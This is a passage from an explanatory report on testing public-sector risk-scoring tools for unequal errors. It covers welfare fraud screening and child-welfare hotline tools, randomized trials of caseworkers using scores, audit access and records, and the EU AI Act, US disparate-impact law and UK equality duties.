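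The agency also has to find out whether the tool chooses investigations better than caseworkers do. Suppose 45 percent of the investigations caseworkers choose find something, and the tool would raise that to 54 percent. Confirming that improvement would take about 480 investigations chosen by each method. If each method flags 7 percent of applications, it would have to screen about 6,900 to produce that many. In the silent phase both methods can screen the same 6,900 applications, whereas a random split would need twice as many.

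### Agree in advance when to stop

Amsterdam used its pilot to test whether the model was unbiased and whether it performed better than the caseworkers. De Koning and Groot Wassink saw the same results but disagreed about what to do next. If the city had needed a written rule for acting on the results, they would have had to have that argument before the results came in.

The rule needs a limit for each gap, and agencies differ on what they will accept. DWP calls a ratio "notable" only if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25. The 22 percent gap between women and men in Amsterdam would not be notable by that standard. DWP nevertheless kept its own model running with a referral ratio of 2.27 for non-UK nationals.

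An agency might decide to stop the pilot at once if the whole confidence interval for any group's ratio lies above 1.25. It would adopt the tool only if every interval lies between 0.80 and 1.25 and the tool finds more errors per investigation than caseworkers do. With any other result, it would continue the pilot to its planned size without using the scores in decisions. If the answer is still unclear then, the agency would not adopt the tool.

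Testing the results repeatedly raises the chance of finding a gap that isn't real. If an agency tests for a gap at three equally spaced points and fails the tool if p is below 0.05 at any of them, a tool with no real gap has about an 11 percent chance of failing. Requiring p below 0.022 at each test lowers that chance to 5 percent. If the tool's scores can lead to investigators visiting people's homes, an agency may reasonably keep the 0.05 threshold and accept the higher chance of failing a tool with no real gap, as long as it decides this before seeing any results.

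## Testing the tool together with the people who use it

In most offices an official sees the score and then decides. The people affected live with the official's errors, which can fall on different groups from the tool's. Among people without the outcome,

FPR of decisions = (tool's FPR × share of its wrong flags that staff follow) + ((1 − tool's FPR) × share of unflagged people whom staff investigate anyway)

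Suppose a tool wrongly flags 25 percent of the families without the outcome in each of two groups. Among these families in group A, staff investigate 80 percent of those flagged and 20 percent of those not flagged. In group B, they investigate 60 percent and 10 percent. The staff's decisions have a false positive rate of 35 percent in A and 22.5 percent in B, although an audit of the tool alone would find no gap. Staff overrides could also close a gap that the tool has.

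Besides overrides, the way scores are used also determines which of the tool's errors affect decisions. If staff ignore all but the very high and very low scores, errors in the middle of the scale don't affect decisions. If a threshold triggers a mandatory review, a one-point error matters a great deal at that threshold but hardly at all elsewhere.

### The Allegheny tool at the hotline

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the state defines it, so the Allegheny Family Screening Tool can influence only decisions about other reports, which mostly allege neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the tool works. A call screener reads the allegation and the family's records, then runs the tool. For each child in the household, the tool estimates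 the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The screener sees only the highest score.

When the high-risk default applies, the screen shows a warning instead of a number. Since November 2018, a low-risk notice has recommended no investigation for some low-scoring reports that involve no young children. The investigators who later visit the family don't see the score.

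The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and it displayed the higher of the two scores. The county dropped that second prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a paper from the county's human services department.

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published a critical analysis of the tool's design choices. One such choice, showing the highest score among the children in a report, makes reports that name more children more likely to pass the threshold. If 15 percent of children scored above 17 and siblings' scores were unrelated, a report on one child would pass the threshold 15 percent of the time, and a report on three children 39 percent of the time. Siblings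 usually have similar scores, so the real effect is smaller. But reports involving Black children in Allegheny tend to name more children, so the rule probably raises their scores more often.

An analysis of design choices can show which families a different rule would flag, but not how many of them the county would have left alone anyway, because that depends on the screeners.

### Before and after August 2016

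Rittenhouse and her colleagues compared reports from before and after the tool's introduction in August 2016. The data cover 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019 that screeners could accept or reject. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool under contract with the county and still work with it.

| Gap between reports involving Black and white children | Before | Change after |
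|---|---|---|
| Screened in for investigation | 10.9 points | −3.3 |
| Screened in, among similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 |
| A child removed within three months | 3.7 points | −1.9 |
| A child removed, compared with the trend in abuse reports | 3.5 points | −1.7 |

The last row uses the abuse reports as a control group, because anything else that changed the racial gap in removals across the county should have affected them too. This comparison is better but less precise, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 3.5 points to roughly no change. Screening has no such control, because the county investigates every abuse report.

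Most of the effect on screening seems to come from the default. Among reports scoring 18 to 20, the 9.2-point gap narrowed by 6.0 points and stayed narrower. The gap across all scores fell sharply in the first year and then rebounded. Screeners who saw only a number apparently changed their habits less, or less permanently, than screeners who needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the default.

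Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at whether decisions got better or merely more equal:

| Share of all reports in the group | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a child removed within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Screened in, no child removed within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Screened in, no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

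The denominator in all three rows is every report in the group, so the figures are closer to Amsterdam's false positive share than to the rates they are labelled as, which are the false negative rate in the first row and false positive rates in the other two.

All six figures fell. Missed removals fell by about a third of a percentage point in both groups, a reduction of 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children. Reports involving Black children went from 2.0 to 2.3 times as likely to end in a missed removal as those involving white children. As with COMPAS, whether the tool made misses more equal depends on whether one looks at the difference or the ratio.

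False positives became more common among the abuse reports over the same period, so a countywide trend probably doesn't explain the improvement. Nobody can make the same comparison for missed removals. The count of missed removals also leaves out any child who was harmed after the county screened out the report but was never reported again. Among the highest-scoring reports, investigations that led to no removal became more common. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that these investigations may still help by bringing services that make removal unnecessary. This is plausible but can't be confirmed from their data.

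The estimated screening gap between Black and white children with the same chance of entering foster care if left at home shrank from 8.8–10.4 points to 6.2–7.2 points. The estimates are ranges because of the selective labels problem.

An earlier evaluation, which the county commissioned from outside researchers, was less favorable. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports a smaller racial gap in screening but possibly a larger one in accuracy. It acknowledges that the evaluation relied on trends over time, which are weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

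### Did the screeners correct the tool?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) uses a different baseline, a hypothetical in which the county investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else between August 2016 and May 2018. The county has never used the tool that way. The gap between Black and white children would have been 20 points under that rule, compared with 9 when screeners made the decisions.

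It is tempting to conclude that the screeners spotted the tool's bias and corrected it. The counts in the paper suggest something less deliberate:

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone would screen in | 71% | 51% |
| Screeners screened in, if the tool would have | 69% | 65% |
| Screeners screened in, if the tool would not have | 45% | 40% |
| Screeners screened in, overall | 62% | 53% |
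| Screened in before the tool existed | 53% | 41% |

Screeners investigated Black children slightly more often than white children on the same side of the threshold. The overall gap in investigations was still smaller than the tool's gap, mainly because screeners followed the tool loosely. A score of 15 or more raised a child's chance of being investigated by only about 25 percentage points, so a 20-point gap in the share of children scoring that high led to a gap of about 5 points in investigations. The other 4 points of the overall gap came from different treatment of children on the same side of the threshold, though some of that may be because the Black children had higher scores within each range.

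The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The gap was 11 points smaller than the tool's, but only about 2 points smaller than the 11.3-point gap that unaided screeners produced between January 2015 and July 2016.

The same table bears on an objection from NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group critical of child removals. It argued that a county shouldn't count a narrower gap as success if the gap narrows because more white children enter the system. That is roughly what happened in Cheng and colleagues' data, where the screening rate rose by 9 points for Black children and 12 for white children. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, the rate for white children hardly moved and the rate for Black children fell by about 4 points. The two teams used different years, and one counted children while the other counted reports. Either way, an evaluation should publish each group's rate as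 well as the gap.

In July 2021 Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors. Several thought the tool overestimated the risk in families with long records in public systems and ignored the allegation. One screener wanted to reject a report with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody, which left nothing to investigate. Supervisors had screened out 21 percent of the children for whom the tool made investigation the default.

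Interviews like these can show why people disagree with a score, but not whether they are right. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted its target outcomes better than the screeners did, but the screeners said they were judging other things, including whether a child was in immediate danger.

Some of the apparent disagreement between screeners and the tool came from a technical fault. Until December 2017, screeners saw the wrong score for some reports. Cheng and colleagues used the corrected scores, so a screener who followed a wrong score would appear to have disagreed with the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) attributes the racial gap in screening at a given score partly to this fault and partly to other features of the reports. It found no evidence that experienced screeners were better at compensating for the wrong scores, so an agency shouldn't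 assume that they will catch a tool's errors.

### Which scores change a decision?

Douglas County, Colorado, randomly gave some of its caseworker teams access to a tool that scores children from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal. It also recorded some of the meetings at which caseworkers discussed new reports. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts covering 207 reports.

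Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and passed over those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they explained it away, usually by saying the tool gave too much weight to old records or lacked context. They weren't hostile to the tool, but Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

In an office like this, an overall FPR or AUC is a poor guide to the tool's effects. An auditor should check whether a score of 19 or 20 corresponds to the same risk in every group, because those are the scores that staff discuss. The transcripts come from the first months of use in one county, and staff may treat the tool differently once they are used to it.

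### Randomized trials

Another Colorado county ran the most informative trial so far. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned families to two groups between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers could see a score for one group but not for the other. They could ignore the score, and even the highest score didn't make an investigation the default. Grimon and Mills followed the 4,681 children in the trial through statewide hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's own decisions.

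Children whose scores the teams could see had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injury on average (p = 0.068, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance). Their average on an index combining six kinds of visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The share of children with extremely high values on that index was 60 percent lower. The statistical evidence for this last difference was much stronger, but Grimon and Mills hadn't planned to test for it.

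Surprisingly, the teams investigated nearly the same share of children at each score with the tool as without it. But they chose better among children with similar scores. With the score available, the children they decided not to investigate later suffered somewhat less harm. The teams' notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's history left the teams more time to consider the new allegation. An audit of the tool's flags couldn't have predicted this benefit, because the benefit didn't come from following the flags.

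When workers couldn't see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than another child with a similarly low score. When they could see it, the rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and dividing them by score and by access to the tool left as few as 23 in a group. A rate near 50 percent among 23 children has a margin of error of about 20 points, and more if some are siblings. The tool probably does narrow the gap, but the trial was too small to show by how much.

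Health gaps between groups also appeared to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant change, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a software error.

They also estimated that using the tool alone to select the same share of children would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided workers investigated. A mandatory threshold would probably have added little, because workers with access to the tool were already finding most of the high-scoring children who went on to suffer harm. That differs from Allegheny, where the default seems to have mattered most. A county that adds or removes a mandatory threshold can't assume it will get the same results as someone else's trial.

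A second trial, in Northampton County, gave supervisors a score alongside the usual case records for 4,752 child referrals. Here the score did change decisions. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. They found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps, but this is reassuring only if the trial was large enough to detect a wider gap.

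### Other places and other officials

Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, compared more than a million child maltreatment investigations in 121 counties across eight states, before and after each county adopted a risk-scoring tool. Investigators used the tools during investigations to help decide whether maltreatment had occurred. Confirmed cases fell by about 1 percent overall. They fell among Black and Hispanic children, didn't change significantly among white children, and rose among high-risk children, many of whom came from families on public assistance.

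The effects varied from county to county, and children were no less likely to have maltreatment confirmed again within a year. This is the broadest evidence available, but it measures decisions rather than errors, so fewer confirmations among Black children could mean fewer false accusations or more missed abuse. An analysis by race alone would also not have shown the increase for poor families.

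Judges' decisions to override scores have affected disparities by both age and race. Virginia's sentencing tool adds points for being young, but Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges were systematically lenient toward young defendants despite their high scores. An audit of the recommendations alone would therefore have overstated the harm to young people.

Having a person make the final decision doesn't guarantee fairness, because overrides can worsen racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues summarize Alex Albright's study of bail decisions, in which judges departed from the tool's recommendations more harshly for Black defendants. The resulting decisions were more unequal than both the tool's recommendations and the judges' own decisions before they had the tool.

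### What to measure with real users

Officials who use the score should mainly be compared with officials working without it, on the same kinds of cases and in the same months. Comparing officials who use the score with the tool alone helps decide whether to automate, which is a different decision. A comparison with earlier years, like Allegheny's, also includes the effects of every other change in the office. Amsterdam's live pilot reportedly lacked a baseline from the same months.

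An agency can start with old cases, giving staff the files with or without the tool's score. This puts no family at risk, and the agency can include some deliberately wrong scores to see whether staff notice. But Grimon and Mills doubt that results from experiments on old cases apply to complex social policy decisions, so a live trial should follow.

The trial should randomize families, not days or teams. Many families are reported again, and under daily randomization a family could move from one group to the other. Sometimes a usable comparison arises by accident. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large US county where, because of a technical limit, staff could see scores in morning sessions but not in the afternoon.

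For every case, the agency should record the score staff saw, their final decision and the reason for any override. Staff could also write down a provisional decision before seeing the score, but only in part of the trial, because doing so every time might make them reluctant to change their minds. The auditor can then calculate how often staff follow high and low scores in each group, and compare the FPR and FNR of assisted decisions with those of unaided ones. The error-rate comparison also requires outcomes for people on whom staff took no action, preferably from a source the agency doesn't control, such as hospital records.

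Staff in the trial should use the real screen, with its real thresholds and defaults. The trial should run beyond the first few months, because Allegheny's overall gap narrowed at first and then widened again.

The hardest requirement to meet is sample size. An agency that wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gap between two groups' investigation rates needs about 780 independent cases from each group with the score and another 780 from each group without it. To detect a change as small as Allegheny's 3.3 points, it needs about 7,000 cases in each of these four sets. That is more than three years of the county's discretionary reports.

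Fewer than 4 percent of the children in Grimon and Mills's county were Black, so even the 10-point test would have taken about 13 years at the trial's pace. Counties like that would have to run the same trial together, with the same screen and the same rules for overriding it.

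## Deciding whether to deploy: auditors, records and legal duties

After the trial, an official has to decide whether to adopt the tool, usually relying on tests that other people ran. The official's trust in those tests should depend on who ran them, what the testers had access to, and whether anyone else can check their work.

### Who can audit a tool

An auditor needs different access for different questions.

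| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the tool flag some groups more often? | Flags and group membership |
| Are its errors unequal? | The same, plus outcomes for flagged and unflagged people |
| Is the label sound? | The definition of the outcome and a sample of original case files |
| Why do the errors differ? | Individual records, including the facts the tool uses |
| Would changing one fact change someone's score? | The model, or a way to run invented cases through it |
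| What do officials do with the scores? | A log of the score shown and the decision made in each case |

A vendor's trade secret is no reason to skip the error table. ProPublica's reporters measured COMPAS's error rates without ever seeing its formula.

Developers have the best access and can fix what they find, but they also choose how to measure the tool's fairness, as Northpointe did when it defended COMPAS. The agency has the records of outcomes and staff decisions but might not examine them. Rotterdam, for example, never ran its developers' bias check.

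A firm hired to audit a tool gets access by contract, and the client may keep control of the report. Galdon Clavell and Magaard list three full audits by their organization in the Global South, only one of which the client published. The two unpublished audits covered the Latin American child-welfare model and a national system for matching job seekers to vacancies. The published one covered Robot Laura, which predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. Among flagged patients aged 18 to 39, the prediction was right for 68 percent of the men but only 39 percent of the women. The system also tended to underestimate young women's risk. Hospital staff can act on such findings only if they have access to the report. Even this audit depended on the developer for its data, which consisted of 2,874 records from one hospital.

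Regulators and courts can compel access to a system. In Buenos Aires, two civil society groups sued over a facial recognition system that the city could legally use only to find listed fugitives. Examinations ordered by the court in 2022 showed that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list. An audit of the software's error rates would not have revealed this, because the fault lay in how officials used the software.

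Journalists and academics choose their own questions but often depend on records laws or an agency's goodwill for access. Amnesty International tried to audit a system in Telangana, India, that links people's records across government databases. Officials refused access, so it published its method and its human rights findings. Where privacy law prevents an agency from sharing records, outsiders can send code for the agency to run, as the journalists in Amsterdam did.

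An auditor's independence doesn't predict what the audit will find. In Allegheny County, a study whose researchers included two of the tool's builders was more favorable than an earlier one by outsiders, but it published figures that others can dispute. Publication also lets others find the auditors' own mistakes. Barenstein could find the error in ProPublica's two-year dataset because the reporters had posted the data. An audit contract should therefore set the publication date before anyone knows the results.

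Few agencies face pressure to commission such work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments across the Global South in ten years, while researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. They blame the shortage on a lack of funders who require audits, not a lack of skill. Galdon Clavell heads an association of algorithm auditors, so she has an interest in that conclusion. But their experience with development teams supports it, since the teams that fixed problems gained no certificate, contract or funding for it.

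### What the record should contain

An audit should leave a written record that a stranger could use to repeat the test. This is how one might look for an invented benefit tool, partway through its pilot:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose which new claims get a paper check before payment. Not for home visits or fraud cases. |
| Alternatives considered | Random checks; a clearer form |
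| Label | A caseworker changed the award after a check. Misses errors that the paperwork doesn't reveal. |
| Groups tested | Sex, three age bands, nationality, and sex by nationality. Disability not tested because too few claimants answered the question. |
| Criterion and reason | False positive rate, because a check delays payment to people who made no mistake. Largest acceptable gap: 5 points. |
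| Result for nationality | 12% of 2,400 correct claims from nationals flagged, and 15% of 600 from non-nationals. Gap 3 points, 95% interval about 0 to 6. |
| Known failures | Rarely detects undeclared savings |
| Stopping rule | Adopt if every interval lies within 5 points either way. Reject if any lies wholly outside. Otherwise test up to 7,500 correct claims without using the scores, then reject if still unclear. |
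| Next test | Twelve months after launch, or sooner if the form, the law or the model changes |
| Responsibility | Names of the official who decides, the auditor, and whoever paid the auditor |

The agency can't adopt the tool yet because, although the gap of 3 points is within the limit, its interval extends beyond it. If the rates stay the same, the interval at 7,500 correct claims will run from about 1 to just under 5 points, and the tool will pass the test for nationality. Without a written limit, one official could call the interim result a pass and another a failure.

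Recording the tool's purpose protects against its gradual adoption for other uses. If the agency later sends investigators to the homes of people with high scores, a false positive does more harm than the agency assumed when it set the 5-point limit, and it has to set the limit again.

The agency also needs the right to repeat the test. Ragnedda and Ruiu want public contracts to guarantee access to documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing. They also want contracts to state whether the agency can switch vendors or shut the system down without losing essential data. A rule for when to stop using the tool is of little use if the agency can't leave the vendor.

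### When nobody recorded the group

Many agencies, like New Mexico's courts and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, can't fill in most of the row for groups. Some leave the data out deliberately, hoping to prevent discrimination. The developers of the Latin American child-welfare model excluded indigenous status, yet indigenous children still got higher predicted risks than other children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only. An agency can keep ethnicity out of the scoring and still hold it in a separate file for testing.

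If the agency can't ask people which group they belong to, an auditor can estimate it, for example from surnames and addresses, but wrong guesses distort the result. Suppose two groups of equal size have false positive rates of 40 and 20 percent, and the auditor assigns 15 percent of each group to the other at random. The measured rates will be 37 and 23 percent, a gap of 14 points instead of 20. In practice, the wrong guesses aren't random. A member of a minority who lives among the majority is more likely to be assigned to the wrong group and may also have a different chance of being flagged, so the measured gap could be too small or too large. A voluntary survey avoids guessing, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

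### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. It bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this ban applies only if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on assessing personality traits. According to an example from the Commission's guidelines, relayed by the law firm Wiggin, police who predict crime from only age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status are presumably breaking the law.

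Most tools remain legal because of the word "solely" in the ban. The ban doesn't apply when a tool supports a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A tool for convicted prisoners, such as Catalonia's RisCanvi, probably qualifies if staff actually make their own assessment. The ban also excludes predictions about places and about administrative offenses. It has applied since February 2025, but about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement.

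Tools that predict offending and are not banned are high-risk. So are tools that help decide who gets public benefits, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* includes an example much like Amsterdam's Smart Check. A system that flags applications for a human to investigate counts as high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal. Tools that only translate applications can be exempt. According to *High risk AI systems*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, a listed system that profiles people can never qualify for that exemption. None of the Commission's public assistance examples concerns child protection, so the status of a tool like Allegheny's would be less certain.

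EU law will require developers of high-risk tools to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, correct them and document their work. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for tools used in benefits and law enforcement. The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

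The duties don't apply to a tool already in use on December 2, 2027 until its design changes significantly. For tools meant for public authorities, this grace period ends on August 2, 2030. An agency that launches a tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the duties. It might also put off a needed redesign, since a significant change would make the duties apply sooner.

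When the duties apply, developers of benefit and reoffending tools will assess their own compliance, because outside certification bodies currently assess only biometric systems among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Equality bodies can request documents from the national authority that supervises AI, which can demand them from the developer or the agency.

The 2026 regulation also widened a rule on sensitive data. EU privacy law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Developers of high-risk tools and agencies that use them may now process this data to find and correct bias, if no other data would do. They have to limit access, keep the data secure and delete it afterwards. The rule already applies, so testing can begin before 2027. But it doesn't require an agency to run any test, and it forbids giving other parties access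 to the data, so outside auditors may have to send code to run on the records instead of receiving them. An agency can test for gaps by age, sex or nationality under ordinary privacy rules, because these aren't special categories.

Before first using a high-risk tool, a public body will also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists the assessment's contents: how and how often the public body will use the tool, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what happens if the harm occurs, including how to complain. The public body must notify a supervisory authority of the results and update the assessment when circumstances change.

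That list doesn't include error rates, so an agency could describe a "risk of unequal treatment" in a paragraph without reporting them for each group. The 2026 regulation reduces the paperwork by letting agencies reuse parts of their privacy assessments. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* interprets the duty as a minimum that national governments can add to. A government could use the time until December 2027 to require false positive and false negative rates for each group.

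Authorities can intervene without the AI Act. Dutch probation officers used a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. After an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broke privacy law, the justice ministry told the probation service to fix it or stop using it.

### The United States

American law allows disparate impact claims only in certain fields. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required a high school diploma and test scores for better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they had anything to do with the work. The workers didn't have to prove that the company intended to discriminate. Courts later applied similar reasoning to housing.

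Criminal justice is different because most challenges rely on the Constitution, which forbids only intentional discrimination. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a study of Georgia cases found the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Supreme Court assumed the study was sound and still upheld the sentence, because the defendant hadn't proved that anyone in his own case meant to discriminate. A defendant who brought COMPAS's error table to court would face the same obstacle. Keeping a tool after an audit reveals a gap doesn't by itself prove intent either. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the agency must have kept the tool because of the harm to the group, not merely in spite of it.

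Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars racial discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, including most police forces and courts. The Justice Department's regulations extended that ban to unintended discriminatory effects, known as disparate impact, but after *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) only the government could enforce the extension. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and told the department to start repealing the regulations. The department removed them in December 2025. An executive order can't repeal the employment and housing statutes, and the Justice Department's change didn't by itself alter other federal departments' Title VI regulations.

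Rules written for particular tools can require more. The First Step Act, which led to PATTERN, requires the attorney general to review and validate the system annually, though the reviews haven't appeared every year. Each review has to compare recidivism among "similarly classified prisoners" of different demographic groups, and the attorney general has to reduce any unwarranted disparities as far as possible. In effect, Congress chose to test calibration within groups and not the false positive rate, which dominated the argument over COMPAS.

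California's SB 36, passed in 2019, requires agencies to publish the items, points and weights of their pretrial tools and to validate the tools at least every three years. The validation must test for any disparate effect or bias by sex, race or ethnicity. Pennington County's judges had no such local test when they began using the PSA.

Wisconsin relies on warnings. Eric Loomis, who had driven a car used in a shooting, pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer, among other charges, and got six years after the judge considered his COMPAS score. He argued that he couldn't challenge a secret formula. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score can't be the deciding factor. Judges who receive COMPAS scores must also be told that

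- the company keeps its weighting of the factors secret;
- the scores describe groups and can't identify a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- its developers didn't design it for sentencing.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The warnings are accurate but contain no numbers. A judge who learns that a tool may overrate minority offenders' risk doesn't know by how much, or whether it does so in Wisconsin. If she trusts every score a little less, she treats a white defendant's score with the same suspicion as a Black defendant's. A table of outcomes by group would be more useful.

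The Wisconsin court also let COMPAS take sex into account because doing so made the scores more accurate. But a separate threshold for each race would probably not survive a legal challenge, because US courts apply their strictest standard to official decisions that classify people by race.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The leading case on software is *Bridges* (2020), about police in South Wales who scanned crowds with facial recognition. The Court of Appeal found that the police had breached the duty because they had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, which the judges understood, but they held that the police couldn't pass their duty on to a supplier. They also held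 that having an officer check each match was not enough to meet the duty.

The police lost because they hadn't investigated whether the software was biased. The court didn't find that it was. An agency that buys a risk screening tool on the vendor's assurance is in a similar position, and promising that a person will make the final decision is unlikely to be an adequate defence. But the duty covers only how an agency decides, so a department can measure a large gap, consider it properly and still use the tool. Someone harmed by the gap would then have to bring a claim of indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. The department can defeat that claim by showing that the tool is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

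### Can an audit certify a bad purpose?

None of these laws prevents an agency from auditing a tool thoroughly and then using it for a purpose the agency shouldn't pursue. Ragnedda and Ruiu made this objection in August 2026. They use the term "bias laundering" for a process in which officials turn a political choice about what to predict into a technical target, auditors test that target, and the audit gives the choice authority in the eyes of the public. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A tool with equal error rates could still serve a needlessly punitive welfare policy.

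One proposal would add a "power test" to existing assessments and purchasing reviews. The test would cover who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. When assessing who gains and who bears the errors, auditors would count the burdens an agency shifts onto other people, such as the hours applicants spend on documents and appeals. Under the proposal, affected people would also influence a tool's objectives before deployment. The EU's impact assessment encourages such participation only "where appropriate."

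The power test can stop a project only if someone outside the project team has the authority to reject the project. Amsterdam's Participation Council asked the city to drop Smart Check, but the city went ahead with its pilot.

Defenders of audits can reply that rejecting a tool means going back to human decisions, which are rarely audited. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it was testing a model. An auditor can run a tool's written rule again on the same cases, but can't do this with caseworkers' past intuitive judgments.

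This is a good reason to audit caseworkers, but it doesn't answer Ragnedda and Ruiu. If an agency shouldn't be investigating so many people, the investigations are wrong whether a model or a caseworker chooses the people. The comparison before deployment should therefore count errors by group for the tool, the unaided staff, and a policy of investigating fewer people.
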